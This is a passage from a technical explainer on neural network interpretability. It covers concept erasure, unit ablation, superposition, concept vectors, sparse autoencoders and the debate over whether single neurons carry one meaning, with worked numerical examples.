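A network can also rebuild a concept after the edit. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object looks in the sky. One processing step later, a linear probe could still explain 90.9% of the measure's variation, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. If the output hardly changes after such an edit, the network may still use the concept, so the researcher should also train new classifiers on the later layers. If the edited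 layer feeds the class scores directly, the network can't rebuild the concept because there are no layers in between.

### Switching off a unit instead

Switching off a unit means setting its activation to zero, or to its average, for every input. This removes the direction along the unit's axis. If the concept lies along a diagonal, part of it remains. In the six-input example, switching off unit 1 leaves unit 2, which can still classify 4 of 6 inputs correctly. Switching off unit 1 also removes any other information it carried.

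*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that an image-generating network still drew dogs after the researchers switched off all 14 units identified with "dog". Switching off 23 units identified with "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also spoiled unrelated pictures, such as those for "realistic man". The evidence is a set of example images, not a measure of how often these results occurred.

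The damage depends on which units the researcher switches off. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied words with two meanings, such as "match". Switching off units that responded to both meanings harmed both equally, while switching off units that favoured one meaning was 5.5 times more targeted. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) proposes suppressing a unit only when its activation falls in the range typical of the concept, which reduces interference with other concepts. Neither approach helps when the concept is spread across units that each respond to it only weakly.

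### What else the removal takes out

Removing a concept's direction can harm other concepts. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the directions of two concepts have a cosine similarity of ρ, projecting out one leaves 1 − ρ² of the other's squared length. That is 81% at the similarity of 0.44 reported earlier for "sink" and "toilet", and 19% at a similarity of 0.9. A slanted projection can leave the second concept intact, but it must stretch some activation vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at a similarity of 0.9.

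The direction may also capture features other than the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe gave weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour learning the concept alone. If removing "crosswalk" lowers the score for "street", the cause might be that the removal also took out information about asphalt.

Some newer methods protect chosen concepts during the removal. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) restricts the edit to directions that leave those concepts unchanged. An earlier method without this restriction reduced the accuracy for one unrelated class, "volleyball", by 13 percentage points, and the new method did at least as well as the earlier one on every class tested. A researcher could protect "asphalt" and check whether removing "crosswalk" still has an effect, though this works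 only for concepts that the researcher has thought of.

Rane and colleagues developed ICON, a method that requires no editing. It divides the variation in a layer among all the listed concepts at once, so a concept that merely accompanies another gets little credit. They trained ten skin-cancer networks with the microscope outline on 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures. The outline's share of the variation at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, in line with how much the networks relied on it. But ICON assigns variation shared by several concepts to the strongest one, a convention that could be wrong in a particular case.

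Random directions are a weak control. In the BERT experiments, removing up to 45 of them lowered performance by less than half a percentage point, so almost any meaningful direction would do more damage. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) adds a control that derives the directions from shuffled labels. The paper counts a feature as used only if it is decodable, removing it does reliable damage after correction for multiple tests, and that damage is greater than the damage from removing a random subspace. In the crosswalk example, one could also remove "asphalt" or "traffic light" and compare the damage.

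Even a direction that passes may include parts the network does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a language model probe that distinguishes true from false statements into many smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answers changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

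### Activations the network never produces

The projection turned (3, 1) into (1, −1), but a layer with ReLU never produces a negative activation. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(−unit 2). This later unit is zero for every real input, but it becomes 1 after the edit and can change the output. The researcher might then conclude that the network uses the concept, when the edit has only activated a unit that is normally zero. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways. They can be harmless, but they can also undermine claims about how the network normally works.

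Part of the remedy is to set the concept to its average instead of zero, as LEACE does. The sum of the two activations averages 3.33 over the six inputs. If every input is given this sum and keeps the difference between its activations, (3, 1) becomes about (2.67, 0.67), and none of the six inputs ends up with a negative activation. In a layer that feeds the class scores directly, hidden pathways can't arise before those scores, because each score is the same weighted sum whatever the activation values are. An edited vector may still be unlike any real one, so the researcher should check its distance to the nearest real vectors.

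*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a more realistic edit for image classifiers, called Evidence Reset. It reconstructs the activations in the part of the image affected by a particular cue and leaves the rest unchanged. It learns the reconstruction from the activations that the same classifier produces for a matched image without the cue. This tests the effect of the cue in that one image, whereas LEACE removes an average direction learned from a whole data set. According to the paper, a cue can still affect the decision once a linear probe can barely detect it, because other units or later computations may already have incorporated it.

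A dense layer has no image regions, and copying all 64 activations from a matched picture would simply reproduce the network's answer to that picture. The researcher can instead copy only the part along the concept direction:

h′ = h + [(m − h)·v]v

where m is the activation vector of the same street with the crosswalk painted over. If the "street" score falls after this change but not after the same swap between two pictures that both have a crosswalk, the network probably uses what v measures. The painting-over has to be good, because v may also respond to a smudge on the road.

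## What whole-layer measurements show about how concepts are arranged

A concept's direction can run along one unit's axis or diagonally across many. If concepts in trained layers were no more likely to align with single units than with random directions, labelling units would be no better than labelling random directions. Researchers have argued since 2013 about whether concepts tend to align with units, and the evidence has favoured different sides at different times.

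### Unit axes against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images that activated a unit most strongly. They then gave every unit in the layer a random weight and collected the images with the largest weighted sums. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one set of random weights shared a loop at the lower left. The photographs selected using AlexNet looked equally coherent with both methods. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning and that its axes, which correspond to single units, are not special.

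They judged this by eye and gave no score. Inspecting the top images is also an easy test to pass, because a few images that lie far out in the same direction will usually have something in common. With only ten digits, a row of ten images may well show just one or two of them. A direction can pass this test without tracking any concept across the rest of the images.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the visual judgement with a count. They tested the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, using the BRODEN images. For each filter, they marked the 0.5% of image positions with the strongest activations and compared these regions with outlines of each concept. A filter counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of their combined area. This threshold is lenient, but they report that other thresholds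 left the ranking of networks much the same. The layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

They then multiplied every activation vector by a random rotation, so that each new coordinate mixed all 256 filters. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested.

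Rotation makes no difference to a linear classifier, so the whole-layer score stays the same even though most of the single-filter detectors have disappeared. A concept can score 94% whether or not the layer's individual units match concepts.

A researcher can run the rotation test on a dense layer using the table of saved activations. For each of 100 random rotations, the researcher multiplies every row by the rotation, finds the column that best detects the concept on the training rows, and scores that column on the test rows. If the best real unit scores higher than nearly all of these columns, the concept lines up with the units better than chance would explain.

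Single units might match concepts better than random directions do, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. The layer therefore does not treat all directions alike, and a rotation before the ReLU would change what the network computes. But single units could still match concepts quite poorly. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) searched for images that strongly activate units in the hidden dense layers of an image network. For one unit, the search repeatedly produced a yellow dog merged with a bathtub.

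### Does removing a selective unit hurt?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, approached the question through damage. They scored each unit by its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for the digit 7 and 1 for other digits has a selectivity of 0.5. They then switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose.

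A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did. In a dense network trained on digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm, though early layers accounted for most of this effect. Many people took these results as evidence that easily labelled units matter little.

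I think the ablation result from Morcos and colleagues is weaker evidence than it looks. They measured selectivity for classes and say the result may not hold for other features. The overall loss can also hide damage to one class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) looked at classes separately. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), removing class-selective units did impair particular classes, though not always the class the unit was most selective for, and gains in other classes often offset the losses, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Duplicate units are also a problem because the network can rely on the others when one is removed.

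These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Later work on language models tends to support Bau and colleagues' view that the axes are special. For example, in the sparse probing experiments described earlier, original units predicted concepts better than random mixtures of them did. Researchers still disagree about why so many units respond to several things.

### Three concepts in two units

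A layer with 64 units can have at most 64 directions at right angles to one another. According to the theory of superposition, networks use more directions than they have units, and these directions overlap slightly. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that this overlap would cause interference in a purely linear network, and that non-linear steps such as ReLU help control it.

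Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three concepts: crosswalk, bus and tree. Both units have an activation of 1 when none of the concepts is present. Each concept that is present shifts the activation vector by a distance of 1 in its own direction. The directions are 120° apart: (1, 0) for crosswalk, (−0.5, 0.87) for bus and (−0.5, −0.87) for tree. We can read a concept by subtracting (1, 1) from the activation vector, multiplying each resulting number by the matching entry of the concept's direction, and adding the products.

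| Present | Activations | Crosswalk reading | Bus reading | Tree reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| crosswalk | (2, 1) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| bus | (0.5, 1.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| tree | (0.5, 0.13) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| crosswalk and bus | (1.5, 1.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a concept appears alone, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. A unit in the next layer can compute a reading and apply ReLU, which removes the interference by turning −0.5 into 0. When two concepts appear together, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. When all three appear, their shifts cancel out and every reading is 0, just as when no concept is present.

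A classifier that outputs "present" for any reading above 0.25 fails only in this last case. If each concept appears independently in one picture in 20, only one crosswalk picture in 400 also has a bus and a tree, and the whole-layer score for "crosswalk" on a balanced test set is about 99.9%. If each appears in half of all pictures, a quarter of the crosswalk pictures contain all three and the score falls to 87.5%. Superposition therefore works well for concepts that are rarely present together.

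Unit 1 responds most strongly to crosswalks and unit 2 to buses, while a tree lowers both activations. Labelling each unit by what activates it most strongly would wrongly suggest that the layer doesn't encode trees, although a linear classifier detects them just as well as crosswalks and buses.

Larger layers have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions, because two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n in size. That is 0.125 for 64 units and 0.01 for 10,000. Small overlaps still add up, so in a 64-unit layer, 16 other concepts in random directions would together disturb a reading by about √16 × 0.125 = 0.5.

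### Why superposition is hard to demonstrate

A unit that responds to several concepts is "polysemantic", but this alone doesn't show that the layer uses superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three other explanations. The concepts may have directions at right angles to each other that don't line up with the units, as in the rotated layers of Bau and colleagues. The network may also represent the concepts non-linearly, or it may build its representations without separate features.

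Counting decodable concepts doesn't settle the matter either. In the worked case, linear classifiers read 69 concepts from 64 units with an average accuracy of 91.5%. This doesn't establish superposition, because the classifiers may rely on a few quantities that correlate with many concepts. If a layer held only how urban a scene is and whether it is indoors, classifiers could still do quite well on "skyscraper", "crosswalk", "sofa", "casserole" and dozens of other concepts, none of which would have a direction of its own. Showing superposition requires concepts that vary independently of one another in the test pictures. Shuffling labels within each scene, as described earlier, is a useful first check.

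### What the angle between two concepts means

The cosine similarity between two CAVs depends heavily on the negative examples, so it does not directly measure how much the layer mixes the concepts.

Suppose a layer has three units, each with an activation of 1 for its own colour (red, green or blue) and 0 for everything else. If the negatives for "red" are green and blue pictures in equal numbers, the difference between the averages is (1, 0, 0) − (0, 0.5, 0.5) = (1, −0.5, −0.5). The same calculation for "green" gives (−0.5, 1, −0.5). These two directions have a cosine similarity of −0.5, as in the superposition example, even though each colour has its own unit. If we use grey pictures as negatives instead, the directions become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and their cosine similarity is zero.

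*Explaining Explainability* (2024) studies such links between CAVs, which it calls entanglement, and introduces plots that show which concepts are associated in a data set and a network. The links matter most when a researcher edits activations. A step along (1, −0.5, −0.5) adds red but also removes green and blue, so an effect on the output could come from any of the three changes. The opposite problem arises when concepts often appear together, because their CAVs point in similar directions.

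The same paper derives conditions under which CAVs from different layers are inconsistent, so that methods based on them can reach conflicting conclusions about the same concept. For example, suppose a concept raises a unit's activation h by 1, and the next layer has two units that compute ReLU(h) and ReLU(h − 2). If h rises from 0 to 1, the next layer changes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), a step of (1, 0). If h rises from 3 to 4, it changes from (3, 1) to (4, 2), a step of (1, 1). No single direction in the next layer matches both steps, so a TCAV score applies only to the layer it was computed in.

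### Concepts that one direction describes badly

The stripes example showed that a concept may consist of separate clusters. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) looked for such clusters in six image networks. For each picture, they trained a set of filter weights to reproduce the concept's outline in that picture alone. This gave them one vector per picture instead of one per concept, and they grouped the vectors with standard clustering methods.

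Some concepts split into several groups, such as nearby cars and distant cars. Others overlapped, as the vectors for cars, buses and trucks did in an early layer of DETR, a network that locates objects. An ordinary concept vector hides both patterns, and Mikriukov and colleagues found that training on as few as 50 to 100 pictures was enough to average out the smaller groups. A good whole-layer score can hide them too. If 10 of 100 positive test pictures show distant cars and the classifier misses only those 10, it still gets 95% on a balanced test set.

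Their method needs outlines and a layer that keeps image positions, which dense layers don't. The nearest equivalent for a dense layer is to cluster the positive examples' activation vectors and report the share of each cluster that the classifier recognises. Some clusters may reflect the background. Vectors from single pictures can reflect it too, though Mikriukov and colleagues treat this as a way to detect background bias.

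Other concepts lie on curves or surfaces. *The world inside neural networks*, an overview by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes days of the week and months on loops, years along smooth curves, and colours on surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. Whole-layer scores would miss this arrangement. A straight line can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, so linear classifiers could score 100% for every day of the week without showing that Monday sits between Sunday and Tuesday. Plotting the average activation vector for each day would show this order.

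We can also start from a polysemantic unit, one with several meanings, and look for the directions that separate them. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, split such units into directions that combine several units, and found that each direction encoded a coherent feature. For example, suppose three units have activations (2, 2, 0) for cats and (2, 0, 2) for cars. Unit 1 has the same activation for both, but adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting unit 3 gives 4 for cats and 0 for cars.

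*DUNE* (2026) instead changes the network, replacing a polysemantic unit with one subunit per concept. If an incoming connection clearly matters more for some of the concepts, the subunits for those concepts get its weight. Otherwise, all the subunits share the weight equally. The subunits' totals before ReLU therefore add up to the original total, but their outputs may not add up to the original output. For example, totals of 2 and −1 give outputs of 2 and 0, which add up to 2, whereas the original unit would have produced 1. A researcher who tries this should check whether the network's accuracy has dropped.

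### Evidence in a few extreme tokens

Transformers process an input as many tokens (pieces of a text or patches of an image), and the evidence for a concept may be concentrated in a few of them. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, scored each token by how far its activation vector extends along the concept direction. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored above the 98th percentile of unrelated tokens, but most images containing the concept had at least one token above that level.

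They therefore detected concepts using only the most extreme tokens. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, this method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for averaging over all tokens and 0.69 for asking the model. It also scored highest on the other five data sets in the main comparison, though its score on one of these, OpenSurfaces, was only 0.57. Including tokens beyond the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens made detection worse.

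Goldberg and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Attention, the operation by which a transformer's tokens exchange information, can update a token's concept score s like this:

new sᵢ = sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ

The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each token i and are proportional to e^(γsᵢsⱼ), so tokens with high scores give the most weight to other tokens with high scores. Suppose 98 tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, with λ = γ = 1. After the update, the scores are 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the lower two scores has grown from 1 to 1.13, and the gap between the upper two from 1 to 1.57. After enough updates, the highest scores become relatively equal again, but the networks tested had too few layers to reach that point.

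This result is about extreme tokens rather than extreme units, so it doesn't apply to a layer that produces one activation vector per input. It matters for anyone who averages token vectors before training a concept classifier, because averaging may dilute the signal. Comparing the average with the highest-scoring tokens takes little extra work.

### Sparse autoencoders

Everything so far requires a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for directions in a layer without being given any concepts. It first converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

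f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₁) + b₂)

ĥ = W₂f + b₁

Training adjusts the weights and biases to make ĥ close to h while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of W₂ is then a candidate concept direction. *Methodological disaster zone* describes the columns as a dictionary of features, with f recording which are active and how strongly.

In the example with three concepts in two units, an SAE with three features could use the three readings as its feature activations, f. For a crosswalk alone, f would be (1, 0, 0), and the reconstruction would be exact. For a crosswalk and a bus, f would be (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the reconstruction would have the right direction but only half the length of the original activation. The SAE can recover overlapping directions, but interference between them still causes errors.

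SAEs became popular after 2023, partly because they seemed to solve the problem of polysemantic units. They have been disappointing at detecting concepts that someone can already name. Arora and colleagues note in 2026 that supervised methods, which train on labelled examples, often outperform SAEs, citing 2025 comparisons by Kantamneni and co-workers and by Wu and co-workers. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview, reports that SAE features generally did no better than simpler methods when people tried to use them for practical tasks such as lie detection. It adds that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might fire on any text with a sense of awe.

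The SAEs' weaker results are unsurprising. A concept classifier is trained on labels to separate crosswalks from everything else, whereas an SAE's features have to cover whatever varies most in the layer and may not include one for crosswalks. If a researcher has 200 labelled crosswalk pictures, a linear classifier is the obvious choice. An SAE is more useful when there is no list of concepts, because its features provide candidates that a classifier can then test on labelled examples.

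### The recent case for neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on individual units too early. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons with SAEs were unfair to neurons because they used the outputs of a language model's dense layers, after the next set of weights had mixed the units together. When they used the activations before this mixing, they needed about a hundredth as many components to explain how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. When they also used a better method to rank the units, about 200 units, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed, reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly with all the others held at their averages.

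Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same family of models without choosing a behaviour in advance. They recorded which neurons mattered most for ten million prompts and grouped those that often mattered together. One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Switching off the six disrupted most predictions. In another test, the researchers kept the six, along with four neurons that rank among the most important in their layers on more than a fifth of all prompts, and switched off the other neurons in the same six layers (about 86,000). The predictions changed very little.

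This group also shows why removing units one at a time can mislead. Shilov and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. With all six neurons off, it was 4.56. With only the strongest on, it was 0.68, so that neuron has a large effect by itself. Yet switching off any one of the six, even the strongest, left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, almost the same as with all six on. In a test like that of Morcos and colleagues, all six would have seemed unimportant. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

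Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The behaviour on some of the other prompts may involve too many neurons for this kind of explanation, but the method could also have missed groups, since it uses only the last token of each prompt and puts each neuron in one group at a time.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, makes a much broader argument in an October 2026 essay that most neurons were never arbitrary mixtures. His best-known example is a neuron in an image network that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars, long a standard illustration of polysemanticity. Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes. It also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. In a preliminary audit of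 the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

He attributes most of the apparent mixing to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron went from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Gong et al. (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, provide some independent support for the idea that the mixing isn't random. They found that interference patterns shared by two small language models could be used to predict how to influence much larger ones.

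The audit numbers are harder to evaluate. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 but has since found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in that model. The tools changed in between, and thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Other researchers still treat polysemantic neurons as a widespread problem. In *NeuronScope*, for example, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) build a system for explaining neurons with several meanings.

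Much of this dispute is about which activations count. Cammarata allows for small offshoots and some other use of weak activations. The crosswalk unit in the 64-unit layer would fit that description fairly well, since it was active for many of the web pictures retrieved under other labels but strongly active for very few. Calling it a crosswalk unit describes its main role but not everything it contributes. Size probably matters too. Cammarata argues that larger models learn narrower neurons, and GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so his estimates may not apply to a layer with 64.

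Even if every unit has a single meaning, a concept can still be spread over many units. Suppose a layer has separate units for V shapes, fur, whiskers and headlights. None of them is a good cat detector by itself, since foxes have fur and flames can form a V. A linear classifier that adds the first three and subtracts the fourth could recognise cats very well. How much a whole-layer classifier gains over the best single unit depends on whether the concept has its own unit, not on whether each unit has a single meaning.
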